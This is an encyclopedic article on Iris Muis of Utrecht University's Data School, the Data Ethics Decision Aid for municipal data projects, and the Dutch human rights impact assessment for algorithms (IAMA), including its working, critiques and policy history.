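# Iris Muis: data ethics at Utrecht University's Data School and the Dutch human rights impact assessment for algorithms

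## Education, career and role at Data School

Iris Muis leads the team at Data School, a platform for research and teaching on data, AI and society at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. She specialises in data ethics, the study of how organisations ought to collect and use data, and works mainly with Dutch public bodies. She is best known for two tools she helped develop. The Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA) is a poster and handbook that project teams use to discuss the ethical questions in a data project. The Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), known in English as the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), is a questionnaire that public bodies work through to decide whether and how to use an algorithm. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations commissioned IAMA. The first version dates from 2021 and the second from February 2026.

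### Education and posts

Muis took a bachelor's degree in law and then a master's in Conflict Studies and Human Rights. She became interested in digitisation during her master's, according to a 2022 interview by the Centre for Digital Humanities, the Utrecht University unit that includes Data School. Digitisation seemed to her as important as the world events she was studying, and she wondered whether power played just as big a role in it. She joined Data School in 2015 and became its team leader in September 2022.

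Some of Muis's early work was on political communication rather than ethics tools. *‘Liberation Begins with Stating the Facts’* (Muis, van Schie and colleagues, 2019) examines how Geert Wilders, the leader of the anti-immigration Freedom Party, used statistics on Twitter during the 2017 Dutch parliamentary election campaign. In one tweet, Wilders linked to a regional news story which said that women in Rotterdam had identified 32% of street harassers as Moroccan. The university survey behind the story contained no such figure. Its researchers had asked only whether the offender came from the woman's own ethnic group or from another. Wilders also posted a chart of welfare recipients from the national statistics office, twelve days after telling followers not to trust figures from the government's economic forecasters. Muis and her co-authors called the practice "information bricolage", in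 which a politician takes items out of context, picks those that suit and frames them as a single story. The paper discusses selected tweets and gives no count, so it does not show how often Wilders used numbers this way.

Muis's current position has several titles. Her staff page, Utrecht University's *I.M. (Iris) Muis*, listed her in April 2026 as Knowledge Valorisation Officer in the department Humanities IT. "Valorisation" is the Dutch universities' word for putting academic knowledge to use outside the university. According to Utrecht University's *Luuk Schokker MA*, a colleague with the same title advises researchers on how to get their work to the people who can use it, looks for outside partners and helps with grant applications. Data School's website listed Muis as Team Lead in July 2026, alongside Machtelt Oudenhuijzen as Interim Team Lead, without giving a reason for the interim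 post. The Centre for Digital Humanities called Muis Operations Lead in September 2026, but it was already using that title in July, so it does not indicate a new job. An older speaker biography from CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection in Brussels, calls her "valorisation officer and team lead". Valorisation officer is probably her formal post at the university, and team lead her function at Data School.

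Muis was a finalist for Responsible AI at the 2024 Women in AI Benelux awards. She is on the 2025 list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics, compiled by a volunteer-led group in New York. DataFest's *Iris Muis*, her speaker biography for a November 2025 conference, mentions both honours.

### Data School and its funding

Mirko Tobias Schäfer, then a lecturer in media studies, and Thomas Boeschoten, a master's student, started Data School in 2013 under the name Utrecht Data School. According to Schäfer and van Schie's *Utrecht Data School* (2019), Boeschoten was unhappy that his degree programme offered so little data analysis. Muis told the Centre for Digital Humanities that the department taught and studied digital culture at the time but did no research into what actually happened on online platforms. The two founders set up a practical course. It needed more teaching hours than the department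 could pay for, so they asked public bodies, companies and non-governmental organisations to commission research projects for the students to carry out. Part of the money paid for Boeschoten's post as a student assistant, for which the department had no budget.

Schäfer has also given a blunter reason for relying on contracts with third parties. Dutch academics divide research money into three streams: the university's own funds, grants from research councils, and third-party contracts. In ten Berge's interview *Engaged research and teaching respond to urgency and needs in different societal sectors*, Schäfer admits to having been "very unsuccessful" with the research councils.

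By 2019 the course ran twice a year, with three partners each time. Students spent about three months learning to collect, clean and analyse data, then another three working on a partner's problem. For the municipality of Gouda, which had the highest burglary risk in the country, a team compared records of break-ins with data on trees, street lamps, dog ownership, neighbourhood WhatsApp groups and the position of kitchens. Some of the data included postcodes and house numbers, so the students could analyse it only in the town hall, on the municipality's computers. Several factors correlated with burglaries, including trees and the position of the kitchen. The students could not show a causal link between the WhatsApp groups and the break-ins. The city and the police nevertheless agreed to keep using the analysis for two years.

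This work led Data School to ethics. Muis said in 2022 that the team at first did only data research, but in projects for partners it soon ran into limits, or places where it thought there should be limits, and wanted a framework for dealing with them. Data School now has two lines of research, one on responsible data practices and AI and the other on public debate online (Data School, 2026). The second includes a standing partnership with the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*. Their joint investigation of online hatred towards women politicians won De Tegel, a Dutch journalism prize, according to Data School's *Impact Stories* (2024).

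Data School has been part of the Centre for Digital Humanities since 2021. Muis welcomed the move because the Centre offered a solid base for growth, while Data School could contribute its experience in making research useful to society. According to Schäfer and van Schie, Data School had relied on projects of three to six months and won its first two-year project only in 2018. They write that it also kept losing good staff after about two years because the university avoided permanent contracts.

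Muis has worked most closely with two associate professors, Schäfer and Karin van Es. Schäfer leads Data School for the Faculty of Science and van Es leads it for the Faculty of Humanities, while Muis has managed the team and coordinated the work with partners. The three also publish together. Schäfer is a co-author of the IAMA and of the main academic article on DEDA. In 2021, van Es and Muis studied with Daniel Everts how gendered language affects search results on job websites. The sites made changes straight away, according to *Investigating the Datafied Society* (Schäfer, van Es and Muis, 2023), the chapter in which the three describe how they work.

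### Entrepreneurial research

Schäfer, van Es and Muis call their approach "entrepreneurial research". They offer a product or service to get into the organisations they want to study and to help pay for the research. The term can be confused with academic entrepreneurship, in which the research comes first and the university then sells a finding.

A partner brings a practical question, its data, some money and access to its staff. In return it gets something it can use immediately, such as a report, a workshop or a guide. The researchers also observe as they work. Muis explains in Utrecht University's *We want to take part in shaping the digital society* that during a session with officials, the team notes whether participants see technology as the answer to every problem or merely as support, and whether they think of any ethical issue besides privacy. An outsider would learn much less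 about this from an interview.

Muis told the Centre for Digital Humanities that a partner finances only its own project, so turning the results into academic work takes extra effort after the contract ends. In *Interview on Entrepreneurial Research* (2018), Schäfer acknowledged to Masson and van Es that the group sometimes had to drop promising research because it had to start the next paid project.

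New products also carry a financial risk. Data School paid an employee for almost a year to build the prototype of DEDA, and two years passed before the investment proved a success. University accounting made this harder because it is set up for grants that arrive first and are then spent according to a fixed budget. When the research council rejected an application for a joint project with municipalities and provinces, the partners found the plan useful enough to fund it themselves.

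### Academic impact and independence

In the Utrecht University article, Muis argues that universities should recognise more kinds of scientific impact than papers in leading journals, because work like hers is "a different way of doing science" and adds value for everyone involved. Neither she nor Schäfer has time to publish as often as they would like. When the article appeared, their observations of officials had led to two scientific papers, but their work was in use in Austria, Sweden, Finland and Greece. Schäfer says their article on DEDA is not the most cited in its journal but is among the most downloaded, and takes this as a possible sign that practitioners use it.

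In their chapter, Schäfer and colleagues call on universities to give more credit to teamwork and to create job titles for people who manage projects and also teach and publish. Muis's own case illustrates the problem, since her formal title describes a support function but her staff page lists her as an author of five journal articles and three book chapters since 2019.

The argument is convincing about effort, since a system that counts only papers leaves out most of what Data School does. It is less convincing about measurement. Translations and downloads show that a tool has spread, but an official can download a handbook and still make the same decisions. A university that rewarded adoption alone would reward a popular tool even if it didn't work. The changes to the job websites are better evidence because they show that somebody acted differently after the research.

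An obvious concern about the model is that whoever pays for research may shape it. Media scholars have argued about this since the 1940s, when the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld defended what he called administrative research, which is done for a public or private body. Critics said such research was too narrow and neglected the political and social setting. Schäfer told Masson and van Es that the dispute between Lazarsfeld and the philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno still makes scholars in the field reluctant to do applied work. He argued that close contact with organisations supplies the evidence for a broader critique.

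Data School has safeguards. Projects must fit its research themes and allow academic publication. The university covers some basic costs and research time, which according to Schäfer and colleagues makes the group financially independent of its partners. It sometimes declines projects, and if necessary the student course can run with one partner instead of three. Utrecht University's *Principles of academic research* also allows all its researchers to publish results that the funder dislikes. Partners don't always get their way on the product either. When one municipality had doubts about a sheet of critical questions on data projects that the researchers wanted to make for its councillors, the researchers tried it out in other municipalities and came back with the results.

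These assurances come from the people who run Data School and from their university, and neither the 2019 paper nor the 2023 chapter gives the number of projects the group has refused. The group has also applied its criteria flexibly. Schäfer and van Schie report that Data School first turned away a maker of fasteners for the construction industry because it lay outside the group's fields of interest, then accepted it because the company was committed and students could learn a great deal from the project.

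There is no sign in any of this that a partner has altered a finding, but partners can influence which questions are studied. Schäfer told ten Berge that he no longer determines his own research agenda and is partly led by urgent questions in society. In practice, those questions often come from organisations with a budget. He said in the same interview that small municipalities frequently have neither time nor money for research, and that it is sometimes hard to get assignments from them. A platform that studies how government uses data therefore risks seeing more of the larger and richer bodies than of the small ones. Schäfer and colleagues warn that relying on contracts alone would create unwanted dependence and a bias towards the issues of the day, and they call for continued public funding for basic research.

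Data School also has a commercial interest of its own. It has licensed DEDA through the university's holding company and offers a two-session course for people who want to lead DEDA workshops. Similar courses exist for the IAMA. The income pays for research, but when Muis and her colleagues report on how well the two tools work, they are assessing something they sell.

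## The Data Ethics Decision Aid and work with municipalities

DEDA began because neither Data School nor data analysts at the City of Utrecht could find usable guidelines for handling data responsibly. Martin Jansen, the city's manager for data-driven management, commissioned the research. In December 2015 and January 2016, the researchers interviewed eight experts, including a privacy officer, a security officer and an analyst whose company sold datasets to municipalities. According to *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)* (Franzke, Muis and Schäfer, 2021), the first prototype looked too much like a general list of values and rules, and gave little help with a specific project. The second had separate modules on topics such as consent and bias, and the third was a poster for a group to discuss around a table.

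In November 2016 the team showed the first stable version to ten researchers, who had no trouble with it. Civil servants found it harder, because in one step they had to look at their project through ethical theories such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and most of them had no background in philosophy. In version 2.0, participants compared the project with their organisation's own values instead.

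Muis told the Centre for Digital Humanities in 2022 that Data School developed DEDA in 2015, while Utrecht University gives the year as 2016. The difference probably arises because the first interviews took place in 2015 and the first stable version appeared in 2016.

Sources also differ on who developed the tool. The university's announcement, *Utrecht Data School develops Data Ethics Decision Aid*, named Aline Franzke, Mirko Tobias Schäfer and the city's analysts as the developers. The 2022 poster, Utrecht Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)*, lists Muis with Franzke and Schäfer under "Concept", but the 2026 handbook lists her as an editor. Franzke and Schäfer seem to have devised the original, while Muis helped develop it further and took it to municipalities.

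### A session step by step

The current version is 4.0. Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid Handbook* (2026) recommends four to eight people per poster and three to four hours for a session. Participants should come from different disciplines, and they need a real project from their own organisation, ideally one they can still change. At one municipal session, the participants included data analysts, a data protection officer, a policy adviser, a project manager and an alderwoman (a member of the municipality's executive).

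According to Data School's poster *DEDA version 4.0* (2025), participants first hear a short summary of the project. Working alone, they then write down one or two personal values and one or two of the organisation's values, with each value on a separate sticky note. The group then answers some introductory questions, starting with the reason for the project, and moves on to ten groups of questions.

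| Part of the poster | Group of questions | What the team discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Data sources | Where the data comes from, how long it stays useful and whom it leaves out |
| Technical | Algorithms | How the system reaches a result, what errors it makes and whether staff can depart from it |
| Technical | Anonymisation | Whether anyone could trace the data back to a person |
| Technical | Visualisation | Whether colours or scales could mislead |
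| Technical | Access and reuse | Who can see the data and whether it would suit another purpose |
| Societal | Privacy | Whether the project needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the privacy check that EU law requires for risky uses of personal data |
| Societal | Bias | Whether some groups get worse results, and any gut feeling that something is wrong |
| Societal | Transparent communication | Whom to inform or involve, and how outsiders can ask critical questions |
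| Societal | Organisation | Who is responsible and how the project affects employees' work and skills |
| Societal | Future scenarios | Later uses of the data, dependence on suppliers and energy use |

Participants write their answers on sticky notes and put them on the poster. If nobody knows the answer, the group writes down an action point to find it. They can skip technical questions that don't apply yet, but should return to them later.

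At the end, participants return to the values they wrote down at the start. Each person sticks a value on the poster where the project reflects it best and explains why. If an important value has no place there, the group discusses what to change. Four concluding questions lead to the next steps. The team can use the completed poster as the basis for a report on the project, including why they decided against certain options.

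The moderator explains why a question matters, asks critical follow-up questions and makes sure that everyone speaks, but does not judge the project. Franzke and colleagues found that most civil servants did not read written instructions closely and wanted someone to guide them through the process. They also saw a risk that groups would rush through by postponing every difficult issue, so they made a moderator compulsory for an organisation's first session. For version 4.0, Data School reworded some instructions so that organisations could more easily use the poster on their own. This should help it spread, but in the developers' experience, moderated sessions worked best.

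Muis compares DEDA to the Game of the Goose, a board game with a spiral track, because the team circles the poster as it works. In the version Franzke and colleagues describe, the questions formed a spiral. Nobody could read them all from one seat, so participants took turns reading aloud. The designers hoped this would get junior staff to speak up in front of their managers.

### One project on the poster

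*Public Values and Technological Change* (Siffels, van den Berg and colleagues, 2022), a chapter that Muis co-wrote, describes a session in October 2018 at a small municipality where many residents had money problems. The municipality wanted an algorithm to identify people at high risk of financial trouble so that it could offer them help early. The participants agreed that the goal was residents' wellbeing, and they knew that an official who turned up unannounced to offer help could seem patronising and invasive.

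The chapter does not give the team's answers to the individual questions. The details that follow, including the numbers, are fictional and show how the current questions would apply to such a project.

Suppose the municipality plans to use records of unpaid rent and health insurance premiums. Under "Data sources", the team would ask how old the records are, since a resident may have paid off an old debt. It would also look for proxies, which are apparently neutral characteristics that reveal protected ones. Data School's example is low literacy, which can act as a proxy for a person's origin.

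The questions on algorithms deal with errors. Say that 500 of the municipality's 10,000 households are heading for financial trouble. The algorithm flags 800 households and is right about 400 of them. Its precision, the share of flagged households that really are at risk, is 400/800, or 50%. Its recall, the share of at-risk households that it finds, is 400/500, or 80%. Its accuracy, the share of all households that it classifies correctly, is (400 + 9,100)/10,000, or 95%. An algorithm that flagged nobody would have the same accuracy, because it would be right about the 9,500 households that are not at risk. The team therefore has to decide whether finding 400 households in need justifies 400 unnecessary visits, and what to do about the 100 households that the algorithm misses.

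Under "Privacy", the team would probably conclude that it needs a DPIA. Under "Bias", it would look for a feedback loop. If officials record debts mainly in the neighbourhoods they visit, and the algorithm learns from those records, it will keep sending them to the same neighbourhoods. "Future scenarios" covers function creep, the use of information beyond its original purpose. Another department might want to use the list to look for benefit fraud, so the team could write an action point to let only debt counsellors see it. When the participants return to their values, somebody who wrote "respect" might see no place for it on the poster. The group could then replace the unannounced visit with a letter.

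### Why dialogue instead of a checklist

Franzke and colleagues start from the fact that the law leaves many decisions to officials. A use of data can be legal and still be unacceptable to residents, and municipalities differ in what they consider important. General principles don't settle such cases because people who share a value can interpret it differently. DEDA therefore has participants state their own values and discuss what these mean for the project, instead of prescribing a set of values or an ethical theory.

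A checklist has a different weakness, since a team can tick the boxes without thinking. DEDA's questions require full answers, and the tool is meant to be used in a group. A professor in one of the test groups warned of a "bottleneck of control", meaning that ethics could become just another assessment to get through.

Evidence from outside Data School's workshops also suggests that principles are hard to apply. In *Paper vs. practice*, Fest, Wieringa and Wagner studied data professionals in the Dutch public sector and police. According to an editorial, *Responsible and accountable data science*, they found that ethical and legal frameworks were disconnected from everyday work, partly because the frameworks were not practical enough. They recommended relying less on principles, examining key issues throughout a project and giving staff more training.

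To test whether DEDA works, Franzke and colleagues collected 136 surveys at 12 workshops in 2018 and early 2019. Participants rated five statements before and after the session, such as "I know the benefits and pitfalls of data projects." Ratings rose on all five, most among those who started with low scores, but the paper does not report how large the increases were. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just spent an afternoon on data ethics will probably say they know more about it. The survey is therefore weak evidence that participants learned something, and it doesn't show whether their projects improved.

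The researchers acknowledge that the answers were self-reported and that, because they had moderated the workshops themselves, they had too little information about sessions run by others. Two teams may resolve the same issue differently, which can lead to inconsistent policy. DEDA also covers only the problems its makers know about. Early versions did not sufficiently cover communication with citizens. A self-learning algorithm can also change after the session and invalidate the team's conclusions.

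### A tool without binding force

Critics can object that a discussion tool is not binding. A municipality can hold a session, fill in the poster and then carry on as before.

Franzke and colleagues answer that the written record creates accountability, because journalists, councillors and citizens can ask for it and check how the team made its decisions. Some organisations have also made DEDA a compulsory step for sensitive projects. Siffels and colleagues add that researchers should not make the decision for a public body. In their view, DEDA can reveal ethical problems but cannot replace a political or public debate about them.

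Making ethical assessments compulsory has had side effects. One large municipality's council required one for every data project, and project managers there called the workshop a "moetje", something they did only because they had to. It came too late for them to change much of the design. In another workshop, some participants believed their project would be ethically sound once they had answered all the questions. They used the problems they found to improve how they presented the project, for instance by calling it a pilot. Siffels and colleagues connect this behaviour with "ethics washing", in which an organisation regulates its own ethical choices to keep outsiders out of the discussion.

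The record is the best part of the answer, but it helps only if somebody asks for it. Neither publication gives a case in which a journalist or councillor asked. Siffels and colleagues also say they do not know how organisations carried out the decisions they made in the workshops.

### Workshops and use abroad

According to Utrecht University, her employer, Muis has given at least 200 workshops and lectures in more than 50 municipalities. The count does not separate workshops from lectures, so it is unclear how many projects she has helped to assess. The Association of Dutch Municipalities has hired its own DEDA adviser, and the Dutch government has included DEDA in its Ethical Innovation Toolbox.

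The Finnish government had DEDA translated, and the university reports versions in English, German, Swedish and Greek. In *The 1st International DEDA Seminar*, Alizadeh Westerling describes two workshops that she and a colleague led with staff of the Finnish city of Espoo, who were developing a service tool that uses AI.

Data School is also adapting DEDA for the media. In June 2025 it announced a version developed with the publisher DPG Media, planned for release to the whole sector in 2026, according to the Centre for Digital Humanities' *DPG Media and Utrecht University’s Data School develop tool to support ethical* (2025). Companies may find the tool harder to use. Franzke and colleagues noticed that civil servants could usually agree on their organisation's values, whereas company employees often struggled to name any shared values.

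### Research for public bodies

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights commissioned the study of job websites that Muis carried out with van Es and Everts. Everts, Muis and colleagues' report, *‘Wie zoekt, zal vinden’* (2021), distinguishes bias that programmers build into an algorithm from bias in society that the algorithm reflects. Language can produce both. For example, some Dutch occupations have a masculine and a feminine name, so a site that matches words literally could show different vacancies to people who want the same job. Van Es, Everts and Muis also published an academic article on the subject, which describes the possible damage as "allocative harm", meaning that a system denies some people an opportunity or resource.

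Two other publications deal with how public bodies organise their digital work. In 2021 Muis co-wrote a report for the Association of Dutch Municipalities on the conditions for responsible data-driven government. In January 2025 Utrecht University published a 33-page manual for the CODIO instrument, which Muis wrote with five co-authors.

The 2022 chapter by Siffels and colleagues describes municipalities in the most detail. At least two researchers attended each DEDA workshop, so that one could take notes while the other moderated. The team analysed notes from eleven workshops, and more than one person coded each set. They sorted the material using a model by the public management scholar Mark Moore, who argues that a public body needs a valuable goal, the capacity to achieve it, and support and legitimacy from politicians and society.

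Municipalities often lacked capacity. At one large municipality, participants did not understand the difference between anonymised and pseudonymised data. At another, an outside firm had persuaded officials to use certain techniques, and nobody there could explain why the project needed them. The data protection officer first heard of that project at the workshop and said afterwards that he would never approve it.

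Officials also made political choices without noticing. One large government organisation wanted to modernise its website and saw nothing controversial in the plan. During the session, the participants realised that a personalised site would give citizens unequal access to government information. They concluded that they had no mandate to decide this and that politicians should discuss it.

The researchers nevertheless found civil servants good at thinking about the public interest, and much better at it than the few commercial groups they had worked with. At one company, a participant suggested pretending, for the sake of efficiency, that clients did not matter. The chapter tentatively recommends better data skills and a clearer division of responsibilities. Eleven workshops can show what kinds of problems occur but not how common they are, and organisations that ask for an ethics workshop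 may be more careful than others.

### Pressure to innovate

In a talk at Delft University of Technology in February 2022, Muis and Siffels offered an explanation for why civil servants might reason well about public values and still approve doubtful projects. According to TU Delft's announcement, *Zeitgeist and data*, they argued that officials come to see innovation as inevitable, feel powerless and stop believing that their ethical objections will make any difference, so projects go ahead without careful discussion. Muis had commented on the subject in March 2021 with Siffels, Schäfer and David van den Berg, under the title "Zeitgeist and data: the danger of the drive to innovate".

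In workshops, Muis's team looks out for participants who see technology as the answer to every problem. These participants are also unlikely to ask whether the project should exist. Muis told the Centre for Digital Humanities that organisations increasingly use algorithms to work more efficiently and hire fewer people, but that "if you use technology, you also have a responsibility."

The explanation is plausible, but the workshops also suggest a simpler one. Whatever they believe about innovation, officials have little power to change a project if they don't understand the supplier's methods or if they join after others have settled the design.

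## The human rights impact assessment: origin and working

Teams using DEDA discuss a project in light of values they have chosen themselves, while teams using the IAMA test it against rights that the law already protects. The IAMA process ends with written advice on whether to use the algorithm at all.

### Origin and authors

The childcare benefits scandal had shown why Dutch public bodies needed such a test. For years the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often because of small mistakes in their paperwork, and made them repay large sums, which left many families deep in debt. A self-learning model helped select the applications that officials checked, and it counted lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

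In 2020 the Interior Ministry invited proposals for a human rights assessment for algorithms. It chose the one that Janneke Gerards, a professor of fundamental rights law at Utrecht University, wrote with Schäfer, Arthur Vankan and Muis. The team tested its draft with government bodies for four months, and the first version appeared in 2021. Gerards, Muis, Julia Straatman, Vankan and Max Boiten wrote version 2.

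Neither version states who wrote which part. Gerards probably contributed most to the legal questions, since the overview of fundamental rights in the guide to version 2 relies heavily on her publications. The consultancy Dialogic has its own project page, *Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)* (2026), which suggests that it also took part. Muis's name comes last of four in 2021 and second of five in 2026, so her role in this joint work may have grown.

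### Purpose, technology and use

*Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) recommends a group of four to seven people who meet in person, led by a moderator. The group must include a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. At least two participants should understand the technology, so that the others don't have to rely on one person's word. Somebody types each answer on a shared screen, and the group approves it before moving on. The group meets several times, preferably a week or two apart and while the team can still change the algorithm.

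A case from van den Berg and van Berkel's *Algoritmes in actie* (2025), a booklet that Muis co-edited, shows how the parts work together. In March 2022 a Dutch municipality linked AI software to the cameras in its city centre. Violence was increasing in the nightlife areas, and there were too few enforcement officers to watch all the footage. The software checked the footage frame by frame for violent movements and alerted the officers. Van den Berg and van Berkel discuss the rights at stake, but they do not say that the municipality completed an IAMA. Where the answers below go beyond their account, they illustrate how a team could apply version 2.

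Part 1, "Why?", covers the problem, the goal, the public values involved, the legal basis and the division of responsibilities. The goal has to be specific because the team later judges the algorithm against it. The municipality wanted to detect violence as it happened, but it could also have aimed to prevent it, for instance by putting more officers on the street. To choose between these goals, it needed to know how often violence occurred and how much of it went unreported.

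The team also checks whether the EU AI Act prohibits the system. If it does, the assessment ends. If an algorithm interferes with people's lives or freedom, the task it supports needs a clear basis in law. Dutch municipal law allows camera surveillance to keep public order, for example, but the lawyer would have to find out whether this extends to software that analyses people's movements. Part 1 ends with an exit strategy, because an organisation can become so committed to a project that it sees no way to stop.

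Part 2, "What?", covers the data and the algorithm. If people wrote the rules, such as "flag a file with more than three errors in the past year", the team examines the assumptions behind them. If the computer learned patterns from data, the team examines the training data and compares them with the situations where the algorithm will be used. The team then chooses a measure of quality and decides what result is good enough.

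The municipality and its supplier disagreed on this point. The supplier measured accuracy per frame, which looked high because most of the millions of frames showed no violence and the software usually classified those correctly. The officers judged the software by its alarms, too many of which were false. Both sides could be right, as a hypothetical example shows. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 720,000 frames in an eight-hour night. Software that classifies 99.99% of them correctly still gets 72 wrong, and each mistake could send officers to a street where nothing is happening. A limit on false alarms per night, agreed in advance, would have been a much better test than accuracy per frame.

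Part 3, "How?", covers what people do with the output. Officers in the nightlife areas took the alarms less and less seriously, and tips from security guards and bar staff proved right more often. A team would discuss whether officers can ignore an alarm, how they can report faults and how members of the public can complain. It would also consider function creep, and whether the people affected have a say or can opt out, which for a camera in a public street is possible only by staying away.

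The last questions in part 3 concern society as a whole. One government chatbot may do little harm, but if chatbots replaced human staff everywhere, citizens could find the government harder to reach.

### The order of the human rights questions

The team begins Part 4 by brainstorming all the fundamental rights that the algorithm could harm or protect, then narrows the list to those the algorithm will realistically affect. Gerards, Muis and colleagues' guide to the questions, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), lists three as almost always relevant: equal treatment, data protection, and procedural rights, including the right to good administration. As a rule of thumb, the team adds one or two rights specific to the policy area.

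For the cameras, one of these would be personal autonomy. People might stop waving, dancing or giving a friend a playful punch on the shoulder if they knew software could mistake this for violence. Equality is also at stake. The supplier had trained the software on old footage, and van den Berg and van Berkel warn that such a system might overlook short people or pick out tall people too often.

Next, the lawyer looks for specific laws and court rulings on each right. The AI Act, data protection law and equal treatment law always need checking. If these laws and rulings settle the matter, the team applies them and goes straight to the closing part, because the legislature has often already weighed the right against other interests and the team has no need to do so again. For an algorithm that helps set fines, existing procedural law will probably be enough. There is much less law on algorithms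 that detect health risks, so a team would probably have to continue.

The municipality would almost certainly need a DPIA, since EU law requires one for large-scale monitoring of public places. The team would pause the IAMA to carry out the DPIA, then add the DPIA's main findings to it. The team would rate the seriousness of the infringement only if the law still left open whether software may judge the movements of everyone on a night out.

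The rating depends on how important the affected aspect of the right is and how far the algorithm restricts it. To judge importance, the team considers how close that aspect is to the core of the right. The core of privacy is autonomy and dignity. Sexual identity is close to it, while choosing one's own cycle route is a long way off. Gerards and colleagues give two examples:

- **Serious:** An algorithm uses data on sexual behaviour to decide who may donate blood. It affects an important aspect of privacy, and the people it rejects cannot donate at all.
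- **Light:** An app suggests a quieter cycle route through the city. The choice of route matters less, and cyclists can easily ignore the advice.

A small restriction of an important aspect, or a severe restriction of a minor one, often counts as medium. Unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race or sex is almost always serious.

A team might rate the violence detection as medium. Freedom to move and dance is more important than the choice of a cycle route, but an alarm only sends an officer to look. If the software picked out tall people, however, this could amount to indirect discrimination by sex, because men are taller than women on average, and the team would have to treat it as serious.

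The rating determines how much evidence the team needs in the remaining steps, starting with effectiveness. If the infringement is light, the team can accept a lot of uncertainty about whether the algorithm will achieve its goal. If it is serious, the team must research this thoroughly, and many false positives or false negatives can be reason enough to reject the algorithm. When the expected benefit does not justify the infringement, the team stops part 4 and rethinks its plan. With so many false alarms, the municipality would have struggled to justify the infringement.

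If the algorithm seems effective enough, the team considers whether it is necessary by looking for other ways to reach the goal and for changes that would reduce the harm. For blood donation, a questionnaire about sexual behaviour would intrude on privacy about as much as the algorithm. A reliable laboratory test would be better, even if it cost a little more. In the nightlife areas, more officers and closer contact with bar staff would have been obvious alternatives. If the team cannot justify the algorithm, it again has to rethink its plan.

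A weakness of this method is that it depends heavily on the team's rating of its own project. Gerards and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure the importance of a right objectively, and they rely on discussion to produce a shared judgement. But a team that wants its project to succeed has a reason to choose "medium" over "serious", because it will then need less evidence. Outsiders could check the rating, and the guide suggests involving interest groups or representatives of citizens, but it leaves this to the organisation.

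### Weighing the interests

In part 5, "Closing", the team lists the interests the algorithm serves and those it harms. These include fundamental rights, but also costs, efficiency and the environment. For each benefit, the team considers how much it matters, how likely it is and whether achieving it requires the algorithm. Gerards and colleagues concede that the result can never be entirely rational, because things as different as savings and privacy are very hard to compare.

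The team then writes its advice on whether to use the algorithm and under what conditions, and must explain whether the project reasonably balances the interests. A senior official or politician decides. That person also receives a list of the risks that would remain after all the planned measures, and must consciously accept or reject them.

A team would probably have advised against the violence detection software or proposed a short trial with a limit on false alarms. The municipality came to the same view after using the software, and eventually went back to ordinary cameras.

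Rotterdam carried out an IAMA for cars that scan number plates to find drivers who have not paid for parking. The resulting measures included a DPIA, and the municipality cannot link the scanned plates to a person. But the scanner does not recognise a disabled parking card behind the windscreen, so cardholders regularly get undeserved fines. A digital card linked to a number plate has not solved this, because cardholders must register it again in other municipalities and change the plate whenever they use a different car. Under version 2, the responsible official would have to decide explicitly whether to accept such a problem.

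### Changes from version 1 and general-purpose AI

The ministry had the IAMA updated to reflect the AI Act and experience within government, according to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026). Version 1 had 57 questions in four parts, the last of which included the final balancing of goals against rights. Version 2 moves this balancing to a separate closing part, where the team can also weigh other interests. The technical part, which used to deal with data and the algorithm separately, now distinguishes between rules written by people and models trained on data. Public bodies do not have to redo assessments they made with version 1.

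Gerards and colleagues describe the new version as streamlined, yet it has 68 numbered questions, plus the closing tasks. It saves work by letting teams skip questions, including 13 if people wrote all the algorithm's rules and existing law settles every issue. The instructions for part 4 mistakenly list section 4.6, which does not exist, among the most important sections.

General-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can do many different tasks, is hard to assess this way because the method starts from a specific goal. Without one, a team cannot judge whether the system is effective or whether something less intrusive would do. The model also usually comes from an outside supplier, and the public body does not know exactly what data the supplier used or how the model reaches a particular answer. Much of part 2 is therefore hard to complete.

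Gerards and colleagues advise teams to define specific uses, request documentation from the supplier and look for ways to prevent other uses. Since the team cannot inspect the training data, it should assume that the model is biased and look for bias in its output. Some risk will remain, and the responsible official has to accept or reject it. This approach works reasonably well for a chatbot that answers questions about passports, but less well when an organisation gives all its staff a general assistant, because the assessment covers only the uses the team thought of.

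### Calls for mandatory use

At the end of 2025 the Interior Ministry still only recommended the IAMA, although parliament had asked the government to make it mandatory for some algorithms. In a motion, Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2022) called on the government to require the assessment before any use of algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to have public bodies publish the results where possible. The House of Representatives adopted the motion. In a second motion, Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) noted that government bodies still made little use of the IAMA and asked central government to apply it to all new high-risk algorithms. A large majority voted in favour, according to the IT magazine Computable.

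The government responded in several letters to parliament, including three titled *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, from October 2022, June 2024 and December 2025. In the first, the state secretary arranged for ministries to use the IAMA or a similar tool in ICT projects with high-risk algorithms. If a ministry found a risk to human rights, its chief information officer would have to give an opinion. In the 2024 letter, the state secretary confirmed that central government would assess all new high-risk AI systems ahead of the AI Act, and encouraged public bodies to publish the assessments in the national algorithm register, with exceptions for areas such as criminal investigation and defence.

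In December 2025 the ministry was exploring a more binding rule for specific types of algorithm. It promised to tell the Senate by the end of 2026 whether it would introduce one.

These commitments are much narrower than the 2022 motion. They apply to central government but not municipalities, cover only new high-risk systems, and allow a tool other than the IAMA. They also follow the AI Act's definition of AI, which can exclude simple rules written by people. Because such rules can also do serious harm, the IAMA covers any algorithm that has direct legal consequences or influences how the government categorises people.

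### Article 27 of the AI Act

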